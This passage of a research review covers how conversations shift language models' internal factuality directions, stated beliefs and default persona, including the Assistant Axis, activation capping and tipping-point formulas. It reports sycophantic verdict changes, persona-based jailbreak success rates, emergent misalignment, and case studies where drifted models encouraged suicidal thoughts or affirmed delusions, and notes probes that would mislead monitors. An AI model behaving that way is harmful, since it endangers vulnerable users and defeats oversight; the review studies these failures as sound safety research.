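Steering may have reversed because later layers had come to use the direction differently. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found a case of this kind by studying how a model's earlier answer influences a later one. Armstrong placed a "Yes" or "No" to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, in the assistant's turn and measured its effect on the answer to a different question about the same topic. In all 22 open models tested, the effect depended mainly on one shared direction. Removing that direction across a band of layers left at most 17 per cent of the effect.

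The direction's influence on the second answer was less stable. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely for 12 per cent of question pairs when the system prompt asked the model to answer as a survey respondent, and for 81 per cent when it described a helpful assistant. The attention heads that carried the effect under the survey prompt had the opposite effect under the assistant prompt. The other five models tested with both prompts did not show this reversal, and Armstrong's direction is not the one used to steer Gemma. Still, the result shows that instructions can change how a model uses an internal signal, and something similar could have happened after the chakras conversation.

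Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested few concepts and few conversations, the latter because each conversation needs its own set of questions. Asking the test question might change the character the model is playing. They did not causally test the probed representations, since the steering experiment used a different direction at a different token. They also did not establish the mechanism behind the reversals.

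### Do stated beliefs and actions change too?

Much larger commercial models also change their answers as context accumulates, although outside researchers cannot inspect their activations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them a task that filled their context, and then asked the same questions again. They also measured actions by giving the models a job and a choice of tools, where each choice implied a position.

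In the debate task, two models from different developers took opposite sides on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer borderline safety requests, for up to ten rounds. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures and then answered questions about issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model's position changed:

| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, actions | Reading, stated | Reading, actions |
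|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

A partner instructed to persuade by presenting information changed GPT-5's stated position in 72.7 per cent of cases. During persuasion, stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. When the models instead searched the web and wrote their own reports, their stated positions changed less than after reading. GPT-5's stated position changed in 1.7 per cent of these cases, but its actions changed in 9.9 per cent.

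The reading figures count changes in both directions, so they overstate how far the models moved towards the texts' politics. GPT-5's share of conservative positions rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. Both net changes are well below the 13.5 per cent of answers that changed.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether specific passages caused the changes. They replaced the sentences most similar in meaning to each survey question with a placeholder, then repeated the measurement on a selection of texts and questions. Masking had no consistent effect. Even with 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 changed its position in 90 per cent of cases after reading conservative texts. The overall viewpoint of a long text may therefore matter more than its statements about the issue, although similarity in meaning is a crude way to find the relevant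 sentences.

Models also change position when a user keeps arguing. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) classified every reply in 300 five-turn conversations with ten models and found that the model kept the same verdict from the first turn to the last in only 31.5 per cent of the conversations. In 44 per cent, the model began with a verdict that did not match the user's view and ended with one that did.

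### A role, a belief or a mislabelled probe?

These behavioural results do not establish what changes inside the model. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the representations adapt to the model's current role. Alternatively, the conversation may change what the model itself treats as true, which is closer to a change of belief. Or the probe may always have measured a different property that matched factuality only in the contexts used to train the probe.

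If the model is playing a role, the direction should reverse quickly when the role changes, and a story told about someone else should have less effect than claims the assistant makes as its own. Lampinen and colleagues observed both. They also cite the similarity between live and replayed conversations as evidence of role-play, but this evidence is weaker because a replay would also affect a model whose beliefs changed through reading. None of their experiments directly measured which character the model was playing, though a projection onto the Assistant Axis might have done so.

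A change of belief should last longer, survive a change of speaker, hold up when challenged, and affect actions as well as statements. The swings in the argument transcript are hard to reconcile with a lasting belief. But the margin in the chakras conversation stayed negative even after the scripted self-criticism, so the reversal outlasted at least one change of role. The changes in action that Geng and colleagues found also fit a change of belief, but those in the debate task fit role-play equally well, because the researchers had asked each model to take a side. The reading task assigned no side, so it is better evidence on this point.

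A model's statements and internal state can also change at different times. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a subjective choice for ten rounds. They fitted a direction that separated turns where the model agreed with its partner from turns where it disagreed. After a model switched to its partner's side, its activations still differed on average from those of pairs that had agreed from the beginning, and the difference shrank over the next few turns. This is evidence against a change of belief having caused the switch, since the internal change should then have come first. The evidence is only weak, because the old disagreement was still in the context and may have affected the activations by itself. In individual conversations, the projection onto the agreement direction also switched between rising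 and falling at more than half of the turns, so a single reading is little help in predicting what a model will do next.

A model can also switch to a wrong answer without losing the knowledge behind the right one. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, added a misleading passage to multiple-choice questions that four open models otherwise answered correctly. In Llama 3, most of the effect passed through one attention head in the middle of the network. This head copies whichever option it attends to, and the passage redirected it to the wrong one. Restoring the head's output from the run without the passage made the right answer more likely again. Persuasion over many turns may work differently, but a changed answer alone does not show that the model's belief has changed.

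*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of role-play and belief. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, and tested statements that each character would have believed but that are now known to be false. For Charles Darwin, one such statement was that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. With a system prompt alone, the model identified itself as the character every time, but a truth probe still scored these statements close to other false ones. Up to 32 earlier question-and-answer pairs in the character's voice also had little effect on the scores.

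Some kinds of training moved the probe's scores much further. Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Training the model on 300 examples of a character's answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.05. Training on harmful medical advice raised the scores of false statements denying or excusing historical atrocities by 0.28. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other areas. When the researchers wrote a false claim into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether it was sure, the character-trained models defended the claim 14 per cent of the time and the misaligned model 56 per cent. Some training can therefore bring a model closer to holding false beliefs, while a prompt that sets up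 a role appears not to.

This also counts against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, because if playing a character were enough to reverse the factuality direction, Darwin's beliefs should have scored as true. The two studies used different models and different text before the test. Sturgeon and colleagues also mostly placed whole statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the assistant's "Yes" or "No". Placing the statements in the assistant's turn did not significantly change the results, so the speaker alone does not explain the disagreement. But a "Yes" after a question may reflect consistency with what the assistant has been saying more than a complete statement about the aether does.

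That possibility is a form of the third explanation, that the probe was measuring something other than factuality. If it measured which answer the assistant would be expected to give, the margin should rise and fall with the model's behaviour, and it mostly does. Generic margins held up in the two conversations where Gemma kept answering generic questions correctly, and topic margins reversed where its answers went wrong. The refitted direction rules out only the version of this idea that opposite day tests. However, after the added self-criticism, the generic margin fell while the accuracy of Gemma's answers barely changed, which doesn't fit this idea well.

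Earlier work suggested that truth probes respond to more than truth. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that putting related sentences before a statement changed the probes' outputs, often even when those sentences should have had no bearing on its truth. They also found that moving a premise's representation along the probe's direction affected the conclusion's position along it. So the direction seems to play some part in the model's reasoning, although "factuality" is too simple a name for it.

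Of the three explanations, a lasting change of belief has the least support in the Gemma conversations. The other two are hard to separate, because "true according to the current character" and "what the assistant would be expected to answer" predict nearly the same scores. In either case, a monitor that assumed the direction's meaning was fixed would have labelled false claims about chakras as true. The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, whose features are usually assumed to keep their meaning throughout a text.

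### A possible mechanism

Changes between layers may explain how a direction comes to point the wrong way. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed one factuality direction from prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B to be honest and another from prompts that told it to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers where true and false statements first separated. They began to rotate apart in the middle layers and were nearly opposite by the later layers. The model appears to retrieve the fact and then transform its representation to suit the instruction.

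The same rotation occurred when a system prompt told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when the model played roles such as a salesperson with a reason to exaggerate. A direction for left and right rotated in the same way when the model described a scene from another person's viewpoint, so the rotation isn't specific to deception. There was no comparable rotation when the model gave wrong answers because it didn't know the right ones.

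Yang and colleagues looked for a cause by copying the average outputs of a few attention heads from the lying runs into the honest ones. This pushed the model's answers towards lies and made the direction rotate, while copying the outputs of the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The lying and the rotation therefore seem to share a cause, though the experiment doesn't show that one produces the other.

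If a conversation about chakras worked the same way, a probe at an early enough layer should still rank the true answers first. But in Gemma, the ranking was already reversed for the topic questions at the earliest layers where Lampinen and colleagues could read factuality reliably. The transformation might have happened at earlier token positions, with attention carrying the result to the answer word, but neither study tested this.

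## Why do models drift from their default character in some conversations?

Role-play could explain why a factuality direction can reverse during a conversation, but testing this requires a measure of which character the model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a partial measure based on how close a model's activations are to those of its default assistant character. They used it to study persona drift, in which a model moves away from that character during a conversation.

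### Building the Assistant Axis

The study covers three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The team listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with help from a language model. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. Different characters should answer these questions differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

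A judge model discarded responses in which the tested model had not taken on the role, and separated full role-play from cases where the tested model still called itself an AI. The team then averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens within each group. This produced at most two vectors per role, and 377 to 463 vectors per model.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction along which it varies second most, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard, to professional ones, such as the evaluator and the reviewer. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end of this component but nearer the middle of the next nine. Roles therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

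Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis with a simple subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average default-assistant activation − average of the fully role-played vectors

A higher projection means the model is closer to its default character. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. The team recommends using the subtraction for other models because their first component might measure something else.

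Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on an assigned identity. When Qwen had the role of an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis is a rough summary, since all the components of this "persona space" together explain only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations on ordinary chat replies.

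### What comes from pretraining

To test whether post-training creates the axis, researchers gave the pretrained version of Gemma the post-trained version's role-play responses. The principal components were nearly identical in the two versions. Both had processed the same text, so this shows that the pretrained model already distinguishes the characters in it, but not that it has a default character of its own.

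In a second test, Lu and colleagues steered pretrained Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axes of their post-trained versions while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious or spiritual ones. They conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. This test is better evidence for that conclusion than the first because the pretrained models wrote the completions themselves.

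### Where drift occurs

In the drift experiment, another language model played the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Each kind had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and the model under study had no system prompt. At each turn, the team averaged the model's activations over its reply and across conversations, then projected the average onto the axis.

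The projection fell only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the assistant's usual range, but fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models, with each of three different models playing the user.

The number of turns cannot be the main cause, because the coding conversations also ran for up to 15. Fading attention to the system prompt cannot be the main cause either, because the models that Lu and colleagues studied had no system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes that explanation for a different kind of drift, in which a model departs from a character assigned in its system prompt, sometimes within eight rounds. This may happen because the prompt has less influence as the conversation grows.

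The team grouped messages by meaning to see which kinds affected the projection. Practical questions, technical explanations and requests to edit a text kept it high. It was low after messages in which users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, or asked it to describe subjective experiences or write in a particular personal voice.

### Does drift accumulate?

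A model's internal state during a reply seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a gradual movement that builds with every turn. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each message's meaning, and used a regression to predict the projection of the model's next reply. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in that projection (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far it had changed since the previous reply.

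Suppose that each emotional message moved the model one unit away from the assistant, starting from a projection of 5. Four such messages would give projections of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Knowing only that a message was emotional, we could predict the change, which is always −1, but not the resulting projection, which depends on how many emotional messages came before.

Now suppose that an emotional message always leads to a reply at 2 and a coding question to a reply at 5, whatever came earlier. The message would predict the reply's position exactly, but it would predict the change from the previous reply poorly. After an emotional message, the change would be −3 if the previous message was about code and 0 if it was also emotional. The regression results look much more like this second case.

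This is evidence against the idea that drift mainly builds up inside the model. A falling curve could instead come from messages that gradually become more intimate or philosophical, or from averaging over conversations that shift abruptly at different turns. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the work for general readers, describes models as drifting "steadily" in these conversations. That fits the averaged curves but may suggest more build-up than the regression supports.

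The regression doesn't rule out an effect of earlier turns. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, each message depends on the conversation before it. A user complains that the model is "still hedging" only after it has hedged, so the message's embedding carries some information about earlier turns. The embedding can also indicate whether the conversation is about code or therapy, and part of the high R² may come from that difference. Placing the same message after several different conversations would test the effect of earlier turns more directly.

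One of the team's case studies suggests that the conversation's history has some effect. The first message told Qwen to play a character who deals in illegal financial information, and the projection dropped. Later requests for ordinary explanations raised it, while questions about the character's past lowered it. The explanations eventually brought it back to the assistant's range, though this took several turns. Qwen, which had complied with the earlier harmful requests, then refused the next one in half of the reruns.

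Gradual drift may also be more typical of some models than others. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare ordinary assistant replies, role-play and stories in Gemma 3 4B, and confirmed the main results in Llama 3.1 8B. Some features distinguished detached assistant replies from immersed role-play or storytelling, which the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. When the user expressed strong emotion, the model sometimes entered this state even without an assigned role, and its replies became theatrical. Gemma entered the state immediately, whereas Llama moved into it over several turns. Role-played characters also kept a core of assistant-related features that story characters lacked, so a role seems to modify the default character more than replace it.

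*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) studied models playing the user in conversations of 20 to 40 messages and found that their activation along a "user role" direction declined as the conversation went on. This is some evidence that the length of a conversation itself causes drift, but later messages in a task usually also differ from earlier ones in content, so the decline isn't necessarily due to the number of turns.

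### Drift and harmful answers

Moving away from the assistant character is not harmful in itself. To measure the risk, Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with 10 unrelated questions to create 2,750 first turns, then followed each one with 440 harmful questions. The projection of the first reply correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), so it accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in that rate.

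Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers, while further away the rate depended on the character. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant. Being near the assistant end is therefore more informative about safety than being far from it. The role prompt also stayed in the context and could have affected the second answer directly, so this experiment does not show that drift in an ordinary conversation would be equally harmful.

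The case studies are closer to ordinary use. In one, a simulated user in distress grew more attached to Llama. As the projection fell, the model claimed a special relationship with the user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. In another, Qwen moved from cautious answers about AI consciousness to reassuring a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality. Drift and harmful replies can therefore occur together, but testing whether one contributes to the other requires an intervention.

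### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried one that they call activation capping. It sets a minimum for the projection onto the Assistant Axis:

new activation = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is the projection, and τ is the floor. If the projection is 2 and the floor is 3.5, the difference is −1.5. Subtracting −1.5v adds 1.5v to the activation, which raises the projection to 3.5. If the projection is 4, the difference is positive, so the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. Unlike ordinary steering, which adds the same amount every time, capping adds only enough to bring the projection up to the floor.

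The team set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections from the responses used to map the roles. This was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably alters some normal replies slightly. Capping helped only when applied at several layers at once, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request, though Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50 per cent. Performance was essentially unchanged on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly. The team chose the settings by their results on these tests, so the reported reduction may be a little optimistic. Without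 capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so a 60 per cent cut would still leave about 26 to 35 per cent of them working.

The researchers also replayed the case studies with the same user messages, but with capping applied. Llama now recognised the signs of severe distress and suggested contact with other people, and Qwen stopped endorsing the delusions. This is good evidence that position along the axis contributed to the harmful replies. It is less clear how the whole conversations would have gone, because a real user would have responded to the new replies.

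Capping does not correct every change that comes with a lower projection. *Social Priors* (2026) studied four further-trained versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned different descriptions of AI users. All four had moved away from the assistant end, but capping did not change how much they endorsed the claims in those descriptions.

The model's internal representation of the Assistant persona also depends on language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built an axis for this persona in each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using fewer roles and questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent versions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains little of the gap between Swahili and English.

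The model's default state was below the English floor in all 30 other languages when measured along the English axis. Capping with the English settings would therefore change ordinary replies in all of them, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Switching from English to Swahili mid-conversation might also look like persona drift. These large differences in geometry had a small measured effect on behaviour. In tests of a jailbreak in nine languages, steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis.

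### Drift in long coding sessions

Coding kept the models close to their default character in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, but *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports persona drift in long sessions with coding agents. The researchers collected 57 real sessions, most of them software work. At chosen points, they copied the context so far, added an unrelated question to the copy, recorded the reply and discarded the copy, so their questions never affected the original session.

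The main test consists of five questions about the assistant as a programmer, such as which programming language is its favourite. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 3. A reply that says the assistant has no personal preferences scores high, and one that simply names a favourite scores low. The control replaces the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

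For Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the gap is 2.23 − 1.40 = 0.83. When Ding and colleagues replayed one long session to 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was close to zero for factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, so the session had not simply disrupted the models' answers.

The gap also appeared early. For four Anthropic models, the researchers measured it at several points in the session, counted in agent steps:

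| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |

Each value is uncertain by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points, but most of the change in the three models that drifted had occurred within the first 25 steps of a 9,643-step session. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and later declined slightly. Compaction, in which the agent's software condenses earlier context to save space, had little effect on the gap.

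Replacing the session with a shuffled or unrelated one produced about the same gap, so the gap seems to depend on the text being real agent work, not on the history of a particular session.

The size of the gap is less certain than its timing. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.165 with the main judge, but it ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges. The gap also varies widely between recent models. In an extension from September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

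### Why the two coding results differ

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while a model answered coding requests. Ding and colleagues judged the wording of replies when someone interrupted the coding with a personal question. If the latest message largely determines where a model is on the axis, it could stay close to its default character while coding and still answer a personal question differently. The question brings out an effect of the earlier text that may not be visible during the coding. It doesn't explain the gap by itself, because the models got the same question after the filler.

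The judge's scale also counts some harmless changes as drift. A model can name Python as its favourite language without taking on another identity, and questions such as "Who are you?" produced an average gap of only 0.09 in six models that drifted. The session used to compare 23 models came from a Claude model, so the other models may have partly copied its tone.

The studies have two models in common. Llama 3.3 70B had almost no gap in its single session (−0.03), consistent with its stability in coding conversations. Qwen3-32B had an average gap of 0.469, positive in all 57 sessions. Ding and colleagues used Qwen to test whether the Assistant Axis explains the change. Text from a coding session had lowered Qwen's projection onto the axis, and steering at one layer raised it again, but the judge's score fell slightly further. The projection and the style of the replies can therefore change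 independently. But Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers for the method to work, so a stronger intervention might have had more effect.

Changing the context worked much better than changing the activations. Inserting one short exchange as a reminder restored the scores to near their maximum in almost every model. Part of this exchange says the assistant has no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer the judge rewards. But exchanges with the same format on unrelated topics, such as unit conversions, also raised Sonnet 5's average score, from 1.54 to about 2. The full reminder raised it to 2.91, and its effect was still strong around 100 messages later. Earlier messages can therefore still affect the model, which is another reason not to treat drift as a reaction to the latest message alone.

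### The persona selection model

Drift may occur because the conversation changes which character the model treats as the speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out the general idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), crediting it largely to earlier writers. On this view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting what people write requires modelling them. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

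On this view, each message is evidence about who is speaking. In pretraining text, a friend or a healer is more likely than a consultant to answer an intimate confession, so such a message makes those characters more probable. This would explain why the topic matters more than the number of turns and why the Assistant Axis resembles a direction that exists before post-training. It also fits the finding that models return to their default character after ordinary requests.

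Emergent misalignment is also evidence for the persona selection model. Training a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The persona selection model predicts this difference because the same code suggests a malicious or careless author only when nobody asked for it to be insecure. Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence from interpretability may be biased. If features that survive from pretraining are easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, researchers will find a disproportionate number of pretraining features.

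The main disagreement is about how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. The "operating system" view, at one extreme, is that the network only runs the simulation and all goals belong to the characters. The "shoggoth" view, at the other extreme and named after a fictional monster, is that the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. The "router" view falls in between. It proposes that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters, which can serve an aim that none of the characters has.

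The router view explains drift differently. If post-training had rewarded keeping users engaged, the router might switch to an intimate companion persona in a therapy-like conversation because that keeps the user talking. The projection onto the Assistant Axis would fall as it would under the persona selection model, so the drift experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues challenges the strictest form of the operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes. In one example, the model continued the message with the side that leads to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time, and with the other side 1 per cent of the time. The pretrained version usually gave the two sides about equal probability. A model that was only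 simulating the user should not favour either side, so the Assistant's preferences seem to affect text outside its own turns.

One possible explanation for the default character's instability, discussed in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), is that post-training leaves the Assistant underspecified, so the model fills the gaps from other text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that characters correspond to stable regions of activation space. If so, a model that has moved into another region should stay there for a while after the messages that caused the move stop. Qwen's slow return from the illegal-finance role fits this, but it is a single case, and the original role prompt was still in the context.

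*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory does not fully explain current models and will not fully explain future ones. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could give models goals that do not come from any character, although they had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025. The drift experiments are a weak test of this possibility, because none of the three models was a frontier model and all answered without extended reasoning.

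## How much context does it take to change a model's behaviour?

In the persona selection model, each message is evidence about which character is speaking, but the theory doesn't predict how much evidence it takes to change a language model's behaviour. A three-turn "opposite day" script was enough to reverse most of Gemma's answers to general questions. In other cases, behaviour changes only after dozens of similar examples. For these slower changes, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that combines the number of examples with the strength of any steering.

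In in-context learning, a language model adapts to examples in its context while its weights stay the same. The belief dynamics model treats this as Bayesian inference, in which the language model starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose a context x contains N exchanges in which a user asks whether the assistant would say a certain statement, and the assistant answers as a narcissist would. Let c be the hypothesis that the assistant has this persona, and c′ the hypothesis that it does not. Bayes' rule gives:

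log [p(c|x) ÷ p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) ÷ p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) ÷ p(x|c′)]

The left side is the log-odds of the persona after reading the examples. On the right, the first term is the prior log-odds, which the formula calls b, and the second is the evidence from the examples. Log-odds convert into a probability as follows:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 per cent, and the formula assumes that the model will answer the next question in character with the same probability.

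Every example fits c and contradicts c′, so an ideal observer would learn the same amount from each one, and the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Language models seem to learn less from each additional example. If the nth example adds A × n^(−α) to the evidence, where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1, the total after N examples is roughly γN^(1−α), with γ = A ÷ (1 − α). When α is 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence.

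For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the persona as a direction, and that the log-odds rise in a straight line along it. Adding m times the direction then changes the log-odds by a·m, where a is a constant. Because this change is the same in every context, they describe it as a shift in the prior. The full formula is:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The tipping point N* is the number of examples at which the log-odds reach 0 and the persona becomes the more probable hypothesis:

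N* = (−(a·m + b) ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

For example, take b = −4, γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and a = 1. Without steering, the tipping point is (4 ÷ 0.5)² = 64 examples. Steering towards the persona with m = 1 lowers it to (3 ÷ 0.5)² = 36, and steering away with m = −1 raises it to (5 ÷ 0.5)² = 100. The probabilities of answering in character are:

| Examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
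| 36 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 144 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Steering with m = 1 always adds 1 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by 23 percentage points at 64 examples and by only 7 at 144. Probabilities alone might therefore make the steering seem to weaken as examples are added.

### How well does it predict behaviour?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that aligned models rarely adopt unprompted: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used 1,000 yes/no questions for each persona. "Yes" was the in-character answer to half of them, so a general tendency to say "Yes" would not be mistaken for the persona. The contexts contained between 0 and 128 examples. They averaged the results over 100 random sequences for each combination of example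 count and steering strength.

They then fitted the four constants for each persona and model. To test the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the behaviour at those strengths. The correlations between predicted and measured values were:

| Model | Behaviour | Tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |

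The correlation for behaviour was also 0.98 in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, although this model took on the personas after only a few examples. The fit was weaker (0.87) for traits that models show more readily, such as an interest in science. Such tipping points may help explain why some attacks on aligned models succeed only when the prompt contains many examples.

These are strong results for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers fitted the constants to data that included every number of examples, so they mostly had to predict results for missing steering strengths. They did not fit the formula to short contexts and then predict long ones, which a developer would need to do to forecast a tipping point before reaching it.

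The straight-line effect of steering also holds only within a limited range. In Llama-3.1-8B, it held for m between −3 and 3 for three personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the answers approached 50:50 even after many examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which builds on the formula, therefore restricts it to a "local regime" where interventions have predictable effects.

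### Is it really belief?

A good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the formula than for its Bayesian interpretation. Anything that adds a constant to the log-odds would produce the same curves, so the data cannot show that steering changes a prior. Simpler mechanisms, such as induction circuits that copy earlier patterns, could also produce the S-shaped response to examples.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate inference from copying. They gave the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B texts that mixed stretches of random walks over 16 words arranged in either a grid or a ring. A correct next word was a neighbour of the current one. A version of the formula with a lower prior for the more complex grid fitted the model's accuracy well, and the tipping point for the grid came later when more of the text was from the ring.

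Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying alone cannot explain this. However, a model that only copied would also need more text to learn the grid, because the grid has 24 links and the ring has 16. It would need even more if a smaller share of the text came from the grid. The activation data are better evidence against copying alone. When the text was an equal mixture of the two, the model represented both at once in separate subspaces. The researchers conclude that inference and copying probably work together.

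*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) derives tipping points without a theory of belief, using only how strongly the current text matches competing continuations in the attention computation. In this account, the tipping point comes sooner when earlier conversation resembles the bad continuation.

### What counts as one example?

In the persona tests, counting examples is a reasonable way to measure evidence because every example has the same format and supports the same hypothesis. Ordinary conversation has no comparable unit of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem arises even with coin tosses, where the amount of evidence is known exactly.

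In one experiment, nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters received either a written-out record of 64 coin tosses or a sentence stating the number of heads and tails. New tosses were then added to calculate how many of them influenced a model's estimate as much as the old evidence did. For an ideal observer, the answer would be 64 for both the record and the summary. For the models, it was 20 to 53 for the record and 9 to 151 for the summary, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

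Layout also affected the result. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss responded to 16 new tosses when they were on a new line, but not at all when they continued the same line as the record. But when three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the counts and added them up, and the 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form.

Li and colleagues propose that models re-estimate the evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 tosses and prevented positions after the record from attending to the first 48. The record's influence on the model's prediction fell to about a third, although the model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view. Evidence may therefore accumulate in the text more than in the model's internal state. If an agent replaces its history with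 a summary, its current answer may stay the same, but later evidence may count for much more or much less than it would have with the full history.

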